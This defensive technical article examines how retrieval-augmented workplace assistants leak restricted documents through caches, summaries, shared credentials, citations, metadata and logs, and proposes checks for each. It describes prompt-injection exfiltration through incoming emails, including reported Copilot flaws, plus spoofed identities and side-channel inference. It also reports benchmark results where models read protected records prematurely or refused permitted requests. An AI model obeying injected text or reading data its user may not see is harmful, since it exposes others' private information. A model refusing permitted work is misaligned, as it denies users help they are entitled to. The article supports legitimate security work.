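Even the zero result for changed sensitivity labels should be read with caution. If a restricted file in the engineer's own tenant is mislabeled "public", the tenant check can't stop it from leaking. The leak would show up only if the scoring used the original labels, so a firm that repeats this test should keep an untouched copy of the correct labels to score against.

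Missing labels are easier to handle than wrong ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a filter that failed open on missing labels admitted 12.5 percent of the documents it should have blocked. A filter that failed closed admitted none, and the quality of ordinary answers fell only slightly. Thornton's check also fails closed, so it discards the unlabelled entities.

### What the figures mean for a real firm

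Thornton's figures for Enron and the company filings come from real text, but Thornton assigned the tenants. Thornton split Enron's departments into five tenants, as if staff in one were never allowed to read mail from another. If a lawyer had emailed a trader, a single department label could make that message forbidden to the trader who received it. The sensitivity labels came from keyword matching, which marked 92 percent of the collection as public. The measures count every item from another tenant as a leak, even a public one, so many of the 7.1 forbidden items per query were probably harmless. The company filings are also public documents that anyone can download.

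The real collections therefore show that the path exists in ordinary text, but not how often it would expose a secret. The synthetic questions also came from templates that named a system, supplier or department in the graph, which gave the expansion a good starting point. Thornton says that existing toolkits, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, check permissions only during the vector search. But the experiments ran on a pipeline built for the study, so they can't show how many finished products have this gap.

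Less forbidden text reached the answers than reached the context. Thornton gave several models contexts known to contain leaks and scored how much the answers took from them. On the synthetic documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate for leaked names, 0.32, and its rate for leaked facts was 0.07. On the Enron emails, GPT-5.2's rates were 0.08 for names and 0.005 for facts. An RPR of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95 percent of answers reveal something. But a leaked name alone can prompt the next question, as "Thunderbolt" did in Microsoft's video.

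Thornton alone designed the synthetic collection, the attacks, the defence and the scoring. This lack of independence is a common weakness in the field. Liu and colleagues had some concern about it in 109 of the 118 studies they reviewed, usually because researchers had tested their own defences. Thornton did publish the code, so others can repeat the work. The mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figures, since any unchecked expansion can cross from one document to another through a shared entity.

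### Loading the whole document around a chunk

Small chunks are easy to search but often too short to answer from. Some assistants therefore search for chunks, then load the neighbouring chunks or the whole parent document.

Loading a whole document after retrieving one chunk adds no risk if the document has a single access list, because anyone who may read the chunk may read the rest. It can expose restricted text when some chunks have tighter permissions than others. Suppose the firm has divided its budget memo into 12 chunks and opened all of them to staff except the one about job cuts. Mara's search correctly returns the fourth chunk, but the assistant then uses the memo's identifier to load the whole memo, including the restricted chunk. With OpenAI's default chunk settings, the memo is about 5,200 tokens long, and the permission check covered only 800 of them.

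The full text is often kept in a different store from the searchable chunks. That store may have no permission fields, and a program that fetches a document from it by identifier may not apply the filter used in the search. The commercial memory service that returned all 164 records it should have withheld had this weakness.

The loaded document can also be newer than the chunk that led to it. If someone added a paragraph about redundancies to a memo this morning and restricted access to it, the index may still hold yesterday's text and permissions. The assistant therefore has to check the document's current permissions before loading it.

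Permission to read a document covers the links in it but not the documents they lead to. If a memo that Mara may read links to the redundancy plan, the assistant should treat opening that link as a new request from Mara and check whether she may read the plan.

### Summaries that blend several sources

Answering a broad question, such as how the firm's costs will change next year, can require dozens of documents. To save time, some systems have a model summarize related documents in advance and add the summaries to the index. If one summary covers 19 open budget documents and the redundancy plan, it may reveal that costs in Leeds will fall because the office is losing three posts. The summary is a new document, so it has no access list until somebody creates one.

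The safe default is to let people read the summary only if they may read every source, as with a chunk that mixes open and restricted passages. If a programmer instead grants access to anyone who may read at least one source, the whole firm can read the summary, because every employee can read at least one of the 19 budget documents. Copying the access list of the largest or first source can also expose the summary to people who may not read the other sources.

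Showing a summary only to people who may read all its sources is safe, but it can make the summary nearly useless. If each employee may read any given source with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others, only about 12 percent may read a summary of 20 sources (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). It is better to group documents by access list before summarizing them. If 19 documents are open to everyone and one plan is restricted to four readers, the firm can summarize the 19 for everyone and leave the plan to those four. The assistant can also write summaries when a question arrives, using only chunks the user may read, but this makes answers slower and more expensive.

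Some summaries of restricted documents are harmless. A figure for the firm's total costs, for example, might include the savings from the redundancies without revealing them. A person who controls the restricted source can then approve wider access to the summary. This decision shouldn't be left to the model that wrote it, because the model may treat a total for a team of eight as no more revealing than a total for 200 people.

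Restricting a document doesn't remove its content from summaries already written from it. The system therefore needs a record of each summary's sources, so that it can withdraw and rebuild the summary when someone restricts or deletes a source. The same applies to summaries of other summaries, which have to keep the restrictions of every original document.

### Answers cached for the next person

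Many employees ask the same questions, so an assistant can save money by storing its answers. Suppose the head of personnel asks how large the Leeds budget will be and receives a correct answer based on the redundancy plan. An hour later, Mara asks the same question. A cache that matches only on the question returns the stored answer without a search, so even a perfect search filter never runs.

One way to prevent this is to put the user's permissions into the cache key, the code under which the system stores and finds an answer:

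```
key = hash(question, tenant, all_groups(user),
           personal_grants(user), permissions_version)
```

Mara and another analyst can share a cached answer if they belong to the same groups and neither has personal access to additional files. The cache key can't depend on groups alone, because a colleague may have been given access to a contract individually. The head of personnel has a different key.

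The last part of the key is a number that changes whenever any access list changes. Suppose the firm removes "All employees" from a document at noon. Mara's groups and the rest of her key stay the same, so without this number she could still get an answer cached that morning and based on that document. But each change to the number makes all stored answers unreachable. This is acceptable for a firm with ten permission changes a day, but an organisation with 2,000 would get little use from its cache.

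A busier organisation can store the sources with each answer and check them again:

```
hit = cache.find(question, tenant)
if hit and all(may_read(user, c) for c in hit.sources):
    return hit.answer
```

The list of sources has to include every chunk that was in the context, even if the answer didn't cite it, because the model may have used it anyway. Checking permissions for ten chunks takes far less time than writing a new answer, but it can let through incomplete answers. The chief executive may read everything Mara may read, so he or she would pass the check and receive an answer written from Mara's much smaller selection. Including permissions in the cache key avoids this.

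Some caches also return a stored answer when a new question only resembles the stored one. The user's permissions must still match exactly. If the system combines the question and the permissions into one vector, "analyst, Leeds budget" may be close enough to "head of personnel, Leeds budget" that the analyst receives the answer stored for the head of personnel.

The rules also apply to caches of search results and of data from other software. Arceo and Narsing warn that cached tool results can leak between tenants. Their security guarantee does not cover attacks that use a cache's timing. If the cache matches Mara's question to a stored one before checking her permissions, she could infer from an unusually fast reply that somebody has already asked about redundancies in Leeds.

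### Text carried over from earlier turns

In a conversation, the assistant usually sends the model the earlier questions and answers along with each new question, and it may also send the chunks it retrieved before. Arceo and Narsing point out that this context carries over from turn to turn without a new policy check.

Suppose Mara is working on a supplier contract and loses access to it at noon. At two o'clock she returns to a conversation from that morning, in which the assistant had retrieved chunks of the contract, and asks about penalty clauses. A new search would no longer find the contract, but those chunks are still in the conversation. The answer she read that morning may have been only three sentences based on 8,000 tokens of retrieved text, so her new question can draw out parts she has never seen.

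Adding people to a conversation creates a larger risk. If the head of personnel discusses the redundancy plan with the assistant and then invites Mara to help with a spreadsheet, the assistant's next answer could reveal the plan to her. Before using the earlier messages, the assistant has to check that everyone who will see its answer is allowed to read them, as Sibo Liu's memory system did for each remembered fact. The software must also hide those messages from Mara, or she can read them on her screen.

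Arceo and Narsing recommend storing each tenant's conversations separately and checking authorization at every turn. Separate storage keeps one customer's conversations out of another's, but it doesn't handle changes to a person's access within a tenant. To recheck access after such a change, the system needs to store each passage with its source's identifier and each answer with a list of every passage used to produce it. When the assistant summarizes a long conversation, the summary needs that list too. If the list is missing, the safest course is to drop the old text and search again.

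### Rules for each step

One shared check just before text reaches the model can catch restricted text from any step that a programmer forgot to protect. It works only if each item still has its source and permissions attached. Cached answers need their own check because they go to the user without passing through the model again. Every check must use the permissions of the person asking, even if the assistant fetches the text with an account that can read everything.

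| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Graph expansion | Check every chunk, entity and relation before it enters the context, and leave out anything without a label. |
| Parent documents and links | Check the current permissions of the text about to be loaded. If passages have different permissions, load only the permitted ones. |
| Precomputed summaries | Admit only people who may read every source, unless the owner of the restricted material approves wider access. Rebuild the summary when a source is restricted or deleted. |
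| Shared caches | Include the tenant, all groups, personal grants and the permissions version in the key, or recheck every chunk behind the stored answer. |
| Earlier turns | At each turn, recheck old chunks and the answers based on them for everyone who will see the reply. |

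## Settling whose authority the assistant uses

All of these checks rely on the application to supply the right identity. If it supplies someone else's, the result is privilege escalation. An ordinary decision about which account the assistant uses can cause this, even without a bug or attack.

### Four ways to give the assistant access

Suppose the head of personnel may read 300 of the firm's 1,000 documents. Ben, another analyst, may read 50, including 30 of the 50 that Mara may read.

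| Whose authority the assistant uses | What it can show Mara | Escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's own, through delegated credentials | Her 50 documents | None |
| A service account's, with no check on the user | All 1,000 documents | Vertical |
| That of the person who built the assistant | The head of personnel's 300 documents, or Ben's 50 | Vertical if the head of personnel built it, horizontal if Ben did |
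| That of a user name nobody verifies | The documents of anyone she names | Vertical or horizontal, depending on the name |

With delegated credentials, Mara logs in and the firm's identity service gives the assistant a token that lets it act for her. The assistant presents the token to the file store, which applies Mara's permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, distinguishes true delegation from impersonation. A delegated token identifies both Mara and the assistant, whereas when the assistant impersonates her, the store's log can't show which of them opened a file.

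Delegation can also give the assistant less access than Mara has. If the firm limits the token to a set of libraries *S*, the assistant may read only *R*(Mara) ∩ *S*. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials with such limits, including some valid only for a specific operation.

Delegation is harder when the user isn't present. South notes that a long task may outlast its first token, so an overnight report needs a way to renew its token that works only while Mara still has access. Even with delegation, a shared index still needs a permission filter. The index holds copies under the firm's own account, so the application has to take Mara's identity from the token and filter by it.

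The crawler needs a service account with wide access, but the component that answers questions usually doesn't. The firm can give that component a separate account that can only call the filtered search. It can also keep passwords and tokens with an intermediary that makes requests for the assistant, so the model never holds a credential that someone could get it to reveal. The survey calls this approach credential separation. The intermediary must still identify the user behind each request, or it becomes a confused deputy itself.

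Builder credentials are easy to overlook. Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, mentions automations that employees build and share. Suppose the head of personnel builds an assistant for questions about holiday rules, connects it to the file store under a personal login and shares it with all staff. When Mara asks it about her budget, it searches the head of personnel's 300 documents. If Ben had built it, she would gain access to the 20 documents that he can read and she can't. The builder is unlikely to notice the problem in testing, because the builder is allowed to read everything the assistant returns.

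The assistant's access also changes with the builder's job. If Ben becomes a manager, everyone who uses his assistant gains access to a manager's documents. If he leaves, either the assistant stops working or somebody keeps his account active to run it. A shared assistant should therefore make each user log in, and should use the builder's login only while the builder is testing it.

The weakest arrangement passes the user's name as an ordinary parameter:

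```
# unsafe: the browser or the model supplies the name
found = search(question, user = request.user_name)

# safe: the server takes the identity from the verified login
found = search(question, user = verify(token).user_id)
```

Mara can change the name if her browser supplies it, and if the model supplies it, a sentence in the conversation may be enough to change it. Kolhe describes a serious case from 2025, in which Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni examined ServiceNow's assistants. An attacker who knew only someone's email address could act as that person, even an administrator.

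*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in an audit of four open-source programs that connect language models to chat channels and tools. One program passes the model the sender's unverified first name, which two people may share. Another keeps a stable identifier for each user but drops it before the message reaches the model.

### When other people can read the answer

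Even if the assistant identifies the asker correctly, other people may read the answer. In an example that Kolhe takes from South's paper, a chief financial officer connects an assistant to a workplace Slack channel using the officer's credentials. A junior analyst asks about the compensation budget. The assistant retrieves executive salary schedules, which the officer may read, and posts the chief executive's salary where the whole channel can see it.

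The analyst's question ran with the officer's authority, and delegated credentials would have prevented that part of the problem. But if the officer had asked the same question, the permission check would have correctly allowed the retrieval, and the channel's members would still have seen the salaries.

The check therefore has to cover the audience, meaning everyone who will be able to read the answer. For an audience *A*, the readable set is the intersection of its members' permissions:

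*R*(*A*) = ⋂ *R*(*v*) for every *v* in *A*

A passage may enter the context only if everyone in the audience is allowed to read it. Sibo Liu stated the same rule for a personal agent's memory in *Authorization Before Context* (2026) before testing it in the experiment on persistent memory.

Suppose Mara, Ben and the head of personnel share a channel. The head of personnel may read 40 of Mara's 50 documents, and 25 documents are open to all three.

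- If the head of personnel asks and the assistant checks only that person's permissions, it can answer from 300 documents, including 260 that Mara may not read.
- If Mara asks and the assistant checks only her permissions, it can answer from 50 documents, including 20 that Ben may not read.
- Under the audience rule, it answers from the 25 common documents, whoever asks.

This restriction means the assistant can answer fewer questions. In this channel, it can't use 275 of the 300 documents the head of personnel may read, or half of those Mara may read. Adding a member can shrink the shared set but never enlarge it. If a contractor who may read only five of the 25 shared documents joins, the assistant can answer from only those five. It can make up for much of this by answering in the channel from the shared documents and sending the asker a fuller answer privately.

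A programmer might try to save time by finding the groups that all the members have in common, but this hides too much. If Mara may read a document through "Analysts" and the head of personnel may read it through "Managers", they share neither group, yet both may read it. The check has to test each person against each passage:

```
allowed = [c for c in found
           if all(may_read(v, c) for v in audience)]
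```

For ten candidates and 30 people, this means 300 checks.

Identifying the audience is often harder than computing the intersection. If any employee can join a channel later and read its history, the audience is the whole firm, even if only three people are there now. The audience for a report that the assistant emails every Monday is the mailing list, including any outside addresses.

Liu tested what happens when the record of who is present is missing, outdated, forged or otherwise unreliable. A policy that failed open exposed forbidden items in 11 of 13 opportunities and withheld one of the 43 items that people were entitled to see. Three policies that failed closed exposed no forbidden items but withheld between 11 and 27 of the 43. The numbers are small and come from constructed cases, but the policies differed enough that a firm should compare several ways of failing closed. The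 fail-closed policy that withheld the fewest items showed uncertain ones only to the owner until someone had confirmed the identities.

Firms may have to build much of this themselves. South found in October 2025 that no popular protocol supported agents shared by people with different permissions. Kolhe recommends authorization software that computes the intersection of permissions before retrieval, which fits the case for pre-filtering, though Kolhe leads the AI agent security business at Okta, which sells identity software.

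### Can the model judge authority itself?

A firm could tell the model who is asking and let it decide what that person may see, instead of computing these sets. Two benchmarks published in November 2026 tested how well models make such decisions when working as agents.

Siu and colleagues wrote 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, which is permitted in one and forbidden in the other. In some pairs, the difference is whether the user has the necessary permission. In others, a document asks the agent to do something, such as emailing a client list, and the difference is whether the document's author is a verified colleague. A model passes a pair only if it carries out the permitted request and not the forbidden one, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

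Without information about who was authorized, ten models carried out both requests in 55.2 percent of pairs and handled only 5.8 percent of pairs correctly. Each model received identical input for both requests in a pair, so it could handle the pair correctly only if it happened to answer that input in two different ways. The figures therefore don't measure the models' judgement, but they show what to expect from software that, like the four audited programs, doesn't tell the model who is authorized.

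The researchers then labelled each document with its author, whether the software had verified that author, and the permissions that applied. The share of pairs handled correctly rose to 49.3 percent. Models now declined 86 percent of forbidden requests, up from 40 percent, but they still failed 37 percent of permitted ones. In an audit of 500 such failures across conditions, 22 percent were refusals that cited the sensitivity of the material and did not mention a missing permission, so a model could refuse to discuss the redundancy plan with the person who wrote it.

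Models also differed in the kind of mistake they made. With full information, GPT-5.4 and three others held back on at least 98 percent of forbidden requests but completed only 33 to 61 percent of permitted ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79 percent of permitted requests but held back on only 32 percent of forbidden ones.

Siu and colleagues also calculated that a check outside the model that blocks every forbidden action would raise the pass rate to 62.9 percent. The remaining failures would all be permitted requests that the model didn't complete, which such a check can't fix.

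The tests ran in April and May 2026, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. About 15 percent of the failures on permitted requests with full information occurred because the model reached the five-turn limit. Most of the tools in the benchmark send or change something, so its results are only indirect evidence about reading documents.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin) covers newer models and scores reading directly. Its agents must use company records to determine whether a request is allowed, and they may open some of those records only after confirming a condition. For example, an agent must confirm that a payment recipient has passed verification before opening the recipient's bank details. The main set has 100 paired tasks. GPT 6.2 Astra handled 59.8 percent of pairs correctly and Gemini 4 Neon 59.3 percent, a statistical tie. The other nine configurations scored between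 10.3 and 54.0 percent.

The two leaders, Neon and Astra, failed in opposite ways. Neon read protected records too early in 34.3 percent of forbidden requests, although it then always refused the forbidden action. Astra seldom read records too early, but it refused or put off 31.8 percent of legitimate requests. Across all 11 configurations, 78.3 percent of the violations were premature reads.

A retrieval-augmented assistant has already failed if it reads the redundancy plan before checking that Mara is allowed to see it, because refusing her request afterwards doesn't remove the plan's text from the context.

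A short checklist almost eliminated these reads, which shows that the models could apply the rules when told which ones were relevant. Zhao and Lin wrote a separate set of tasks, 12 of which involved protected records, and ran each three times on four models. In some runs they added the checklist, about 60 words that named the relevant policy and the conditions to confirm but didn't say whether the conditions held. On those 12 tasks, success rates ranged from 30.6 to 86.1 percent across the models without the checklist and from 97.2 to 100 percent with it. Premature reads fell from 54 to one in 144 runs.

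But someone has to know which conditions apply before writing such a checklist, and Zhao and Lin didn't test a general reminder to check authorization first. Only one model's improvement remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The scores on the 100-task set also depend on which tasks it includes, since 42 of them restrict reading and the authors chose tasks partly by how models performed on them.

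Even a perfect score in such a test wouldn't justify removing the enforced check. Three of the four models made no premature reads in 36 runs with the checklist. If the runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the rate were only 1 percent and 40 questions a day involved records that the asker may not read, the firm would have a premature read every two or three days. The runs also didn't include anyone trying to mislead the model.

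*TRAP* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2026) proves that no instruction in a prompt can guarantee zero leakage while the model can still use the private information for its task, because a language model assigns some probability above zero to every possible answer. The proof doesn't show that the remaining risk is large, and a firm might accept a tiny risk.

In their tests of 22 models, though, the risk was large. Each document contained private details, such as a passport number, that the model needed for a task. Every model that completed more than 60 percent of the tasks disclosed the private detail in over 73 percent of cases when someone simply asked for it. Some of those disclosures might be proper in real use, because an authorized payroll officer could ask the same question, but the model can't tell who is asking.

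Moon and colleagues propose replacing private values with keys before the model receives the document, and letting the tool look up the real values. This works for a bank account number that the model only has to pass along, but it wouldn't work for the redundancy plan, which the model has to read to answer questions about it.

### Hostile text that borrows the victim's access

An outsider can sometimes use another person's access even when the assistant checks permissions correctly. Suppose an outsider sends the head of personnel an email containing instructions for the model. Later, the head of personnel asks the assistant about next year's staffing. The search returns both the redundancy plan and the outsider's email, and both go into the model's context. If the model follows the instructions, it may send details of the plan somewhere the outsider can read them.

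Even a perfect document filter doesn't stop this, because it checks documents only against the permissions of the person who asked. The head of personnel is allowed to read both the plan and the email, so *K*(*q*, *u*) ⊆ *R*(*u*) holds even though the stranger receives the data. Willison (2025) describes the general pattern as a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Willison was responding to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft had just fixed.

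Researchers found further flaws in Copilot in 2026. In June, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which could have given an attacker the victim's emails and indexed files after one click on a link, The Next Web reported. Microsoft has patched it, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). In December, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) disclosed three ways for an incoming email to make Copilot leak data. Microsoft had patched all three by 15 November, and the researchers knew of no exploitation, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

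Kolhe groups EchoLeak with the shared-channel problem because in both cases the system authorized the retrieval but not the recipient. That is accurate, but the audience rule doesn't solve both problems. It intersects the permissions of people the system knows about, and an attacker's server isn't on the channel's member list. The firm also has to control every way an answer can leave, including links, saved files and messages, and allow only approved destinations. Even these controls can fail, and AIAIAI.FYI notes that a documented block on outbound traffic failed in the ReLeak case.

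Labelling text by its source reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In the pairs where a document asked for an action, labels showing whether the software had verified the author led models not to act on 91 percent of requests from unverified authors, but the models still carried out the other 9 percent. The example Siu and colleagues print is an ordinary polite memo, and a determined attacker would probably choose more persuasive wording.

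The assistant's credentials limit how much an attacker can take. An attack through Mara's session can reach her 50 documents, one through the head of personnel's session can reach 300, and one through an unfiltered service account can reach all 1,000. The firm can also exclude text written by outsiders from any context that contains its most sensitive files. The head of personnel would then have to compare a recruitment agency's email with the redundancy plan without the assistant's help.

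## Removing leaks from citations, metadata and redacted answers

An assistant that uses the right identity and keeps forbidden text out of the context can still disclose restricted information, because the model writes only part of the reply. The application adds sources, links and suggestions, and often sends data that never appears on the screen.

Suppose the permission filter in Mara's firm removes the redundancy plan before any text reaches the model. Mara asks about next year's budget and gets a harmless answer, but the source list below it includes "Redundancy plan 2027, Finance team". She learns from the title alone that the plan exists, which team it affects and in which year.

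### The fault in the response

The server sent this object to Mara's browser:

```
{
  "answer": "The guidelines set no figure for your team yet.",
  "citations": [
    { "title": "Budget guidelines 2027", "link": "/files/311" },
    { "title":  "Redundancy plan 2027, Finance team",
      "path":   "/Personnel/Restricted/Leeds/",
      "author": "Head of Personnel",
      "edited": "30 November",
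      "link":   "/files/874" }
  ],
  "matches_found": 10,
  "matches_shown": 9
}
```

The programmer built the citations from everything the search had returned, instead of from the chunks that passed the filter:

```
found   = index.search(q, k = 10)
allowed = [c for c in found if may_read(user, c)]
answer  = model(question, allowed)

citations = [source(c) for c in found]       # the fault
citations = [source(c) for c in allowed]     # the repair
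```

Pre-filtering prevents this mistake, because `found` then contains only permitted chunks. But the two match counts also reveal that the search found something Mara may not see. The condition *K* ⊆ *R* can't catch either leak because it covers only the context. A stricter condition covers the whole reply. If *D* is the set of all chunks in the library, then

reply(*q*, *u*, *D*) = reply(*q*, *u*, *R*(*u*))

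Mara should get the same reply she would get if the documents she isn't allowed to read didn't exist. If the model's wording varies randomly, each possible reply should have the same probability in both cases. Security researchers call this property noninterference.

| Part of the reply | What Mara could learn from it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Title, author and date | There is a redundancy plan, and the head of personnel edited it last week | Build citations only from the authorized context |
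| File path | A memo she may read is in a folder called "Leeds closure" | Leave the path out |
| Preview | The first two lines of the plan | Check permission before creating or showing it |
| Search suggestions | Typing "redun" brings up the plan's full title | Suggest only from documents she may read |
| Result count | One matching file is hidden from her | Count after filtering |
| Refusal | "You don't have access to the redundancy plan" | Use the reply for a file that doesn't exist |

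Hiding a field on the screen doesn't protect it, because a user can read everything the server sent with the browser's developer tools. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (2025) found this problem in GPTs, the custom assistants that people build on ChatGPT. Of 651,022 GPTs, 154,870 had attached files to answer from, with about four files each. Their metadata exposed the files' identifiers, types and number, although the GPTs' introduction pages needed none of these. The study attributes the problem to designs that filter data on the user's device instead of the server.

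Even a small signal can reveal restricted information if Mara can repeat her search. Suppose the count shows whether any hidden file matches, and she can search for several team names at once. She can then identify the affected team among 20 in five searches, because five yes-or-no results distinguish up to 2⁵ = 32 possibilities.

Relevance scores can also leak information. Keyword search gives rare words more weight, commonly ln(*N*/*n*) for a word that occurs in *n* of *N* documents. If only one of the firm's 1,000 documents contained "redundancy", the word's weight would be 6.9. If eight restricted documents also contained it, the weight would drop to 4.7. Mara could notice this by comparing the score with the score for a word she knows to be unique. Few employees would try this, but most have no use for the scores, so the application can leave them out.

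### Links and response times

A citation link needs its own permission check when someone opens it, because that person may have lost access since the assistant wrote the answer, or may have received the link from a colleague. If the link leads to the original file store, the store makes this check. But some assistants show a preview from their own copy of the file, or create a temporary link that works for anyone who has it. In both cases, the application has to check the current permissions itself.

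The reply to a forbidden link should match the reply to a link that leads nowhere. Web servers have separate codes for the two cases, 403 for "forbidden" and 404 for "not found", and the difference confirms that a file exists even if the visible message is the same. It is safest to handle both cases with one lookup:

```
file = store.find(id, where = may_read(user, file))
if file is None:
    return 404, "No file you can open matches this link."
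```

A single lookup also reduces differences in response time. Suppose the server takes 40 milliseconds when a file doesn't exist and 55 when it exists and needs a permission check. If individual times vary with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, one request can't reliably distinguish the two cases. After 100 requests of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 30 × √(2/100) ≈ 4.2 milliseconds, small enough to detect the 15-millisecond gap.

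Timing is much less useful in a chat because the model's writing time might vary by a second. Mara would need about 110,000 questions of each kind to be equally certain. Firms should therefore focus on links and search boxes, and limit how fast one person can send requests.

### What identical replies cost honest users

In a chat, the assistant can reply "I couldn't find this in the documents you can read" both when the information doesn't exist and when the user isn't allowed to see it. If a restricted document describes planned redundancies, the assistant shouldn't say that none are planned, because that would be false.

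This reply protects the plan, but honest users can't tell what to request access to. Suppose someone forgot to add a new payroll manager to the plan's access list. The assistant finds nothing, so the manager may conclude that nobody has written a plan and start another one. If the reply had been an ordinary "access denied", the manager could have sent an email requesting access.

Microsoft says that when a firm uses labels to stop Copilot from processing certain files, those files still appear in its citations, although Copilot doesn't use their content. This isn't an authorization bypass, since Copilot shows the files only to people who have permission to open them. But if the head of personnel has shared a redundancy plan too widely and the firm relies on a label to keep it out of Copilot's answers, an employee who shouldn't have access still gets the title and a link to the file.

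Tony Redmond describes the same behaviour in Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways*, where Copilot listed several sensitive documents and reported that they were protected. Redmond notes that sensitivity labels have never protected metadata, so Copilot can find a file with "downsizing plan" in its title. If Microsoft stopped indexing metadata, people couldn't search for protected files they are entitled to open, and legal searches would miss them. Redmond advises keeping revealing words out of titles, though a title like "Project 14" also makes a plan harder to find for the people allowed to read it.

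A firm can set different rules for different documents. For an archive of old supplier contracts, it can show everyone the titles with a button for requesting access. For a redundancy plan whose title is secret, it should show nothing to people without access. The assistant can also offer a link to a records team after every unsuccessful search. Because the link always appears, it doesn't reveal whether a restricted document exists. The records team has to avoid revealing this in its replies too.

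### Published product flaws

Several published flaws involve metadata, including one in Open WebUI, an AI platform that organisations run on their own computers. According to *CVE-2026-54016* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, a logged-in user could give a search tool the identifier of any knowledge base (a collection of files). In some configurations, the tool returned details of the files without checking whether the user could read them. Version 0.9.6 fixed this.

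Open WebUI's knowledge base identifiers are random and practically impossible to guess, but another flaw gave every user the identifiers, names and descriptions of all knowledge bases. Corgea, a security company, lists the flaw's severity as only 4.3 out of 10, but notes that it made more serious attacks possible, including a bypass of access control in vector search. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44560* (2026) describes a flaw of that kind, in which three of the five routes Open WebUI used to look up sources for an answer had no permission check, so users could extract the content of other people's files.

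The search in LobeChat, another assistant, didn't restrict results to the user's own files. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-59098*, an attacker who supplied the identifier of another person's file could get the file's text, name and metadata.

The search engine Elasticsearch normally disables its search-suggestion and profiling functions when document-level security is on. OSV's *CVE-2021-22135* (2021) reports that certain queries could re-enable them and reveal that hidden documents exist.

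Knostic, a security company, found that users who had lost access to a file could still get details of its content from Copilot, probably because permission changes reached Copilot late. Microsoft has since fixed this.

These cases are too few to show how common such leaks are, and none involves a citation list or a preview. Leaks through citations and previews may go unreported, since an employee who notices a revealing title among an answer's sources has little reason to file a security report.

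### Logs with more readers than the documents

Engineers often record a trace of each question so that they can investigate bad answers. A full trace contains the question, the retrieved chunks, the context and the answer. When the head of personnel asks about the redundancy plan, the assistant correctly adds the plan's text to the context, but the trace then stores a copy. If 25 engineers can open the tracing tool, 25 more people can read a document meant for four, even though every permission check worked.

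Traces also grow quickly. If the firm's 200 employees each ask 20 questions a day and each context holds 8,000 tokens, the traces record 32 million tokens of document text daily. The whole library holds about 5.2 million tokens, assuming an average of 5,200 per document. Much of the traced text is repeated, but within weeks the tracing tool could hold a copy of most documents that anyone asks about.

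A safer trace records the user's identity, the chunk identifiers and each permission decision, but no document text or titles. An engineer who needs the text can open the source under their own permissions. Leaving out the text makes some faults harder to reproduce, so the firm might keep full traces for a few days in a separate store that only two or three people can open. It should also restrict access to users' questions, because a question such as "How do we tell the Finance team about the three redundancies?" reveals the redundancies without any retrieved text.

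### Why removing wording doesn't remove facts

An output filter can miss a paraphrase. A filter that deletes "the Finance team will lose three posts" can still let through a sentence saying that a team of eight will have five members next year.

*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) defines a leakage attack by whether the system reproduces sensitive text. In its example, someone asks a medical assistant about the side effects of radiation therapy and gets details from a patient's record. One basic remedy it lists is to tell the model not to reproduce documents word for word, but a paraphrase could still identify the patient. In *SoK* (2026), Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues reviewed 72 works on privacy in retrieval-augmented systems and found that few explicitly state what form of leakage they aim to prevent.

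The output guard that Liu and colleagues tested stopped an attacker from copying long passages but not from recovering facts. The guard deleted any sequence of eight tokens that matched a protected document, even if the spacing or punctuation had changed. They tested it on 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. For each document, people wrote three questions about its facts, and the attacker never saw these questions. The attacker was a program that had three queries per document and chose the later ones after seeing which text the guard had released or removed.

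The results for Qwen3-8B cover 40 protected documents that the search had successfully retrieved:

| Protection | Answers that visibly copied 20 tokens or more | Hidden facts recovered | Source document identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 60.0% | 25.0% |
| Output guard | 0.0% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| Permission filter and output guard | 0.0% | 22.5% | 20.0% |

With so few documents, the true share of facts recovered despite the guard could plausibly be between 37 and 61 percent. The rise in identified sources, from 25.0 to 42.5 percent, could be chance, but there is no sign that the guard made identification harder.

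The figures may overstate the risk to a private library. Qwen3-8B produced about a quarter of the expected content on ordinary questions without any documents, so some of the "recovered" facts may have come from the model's training. The attacker also recovered more facts from Wikipedia articles (62.7 percent) than from scientific papers (24.4 percent), and a firm's unpublished plan wouldn't be in the training data.

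To identify a source, the researchers compared the answer with candidate documents and checked whether the right one ranked first, so an attacker needs access to the candidates. The topic alone can also reveal the source. In a separate check, the question without any answer identified the right Wikipedia article 97.5 percent of the time, but the right scientific paper only 27.5 percent of the time.

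Adding a permission filter cut the share of facts recovered by more than half, to 22.5 percent. That figure doesn't necessarily mean the filter failed, because the permissions on some documents allowed reading and prohibited only quotation.

The guard's effect also depended on the model. People who compared answers with their sources judged that substantial recovery occurred in 66.7 percent of Phi-4-14B answers without the guard and 38.9 percent with it. On Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 33.3 percent to zero. Each group had 18 answers. The guard had to handle spacing and punctuation, because a simpler guard missed 95.7 percent of the copies on Qwen3-8B when the attacker broke up the copied text with separators.

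Visible redactions can help an attacker. Mara could ask the assistant to write "the Finance team will lose two posts in April", then try the same sentence with three and with four. If the filter deletes only the version with three, she can infer that three is the correct number. She could infer the same if the filter withheld the entire answer instead.

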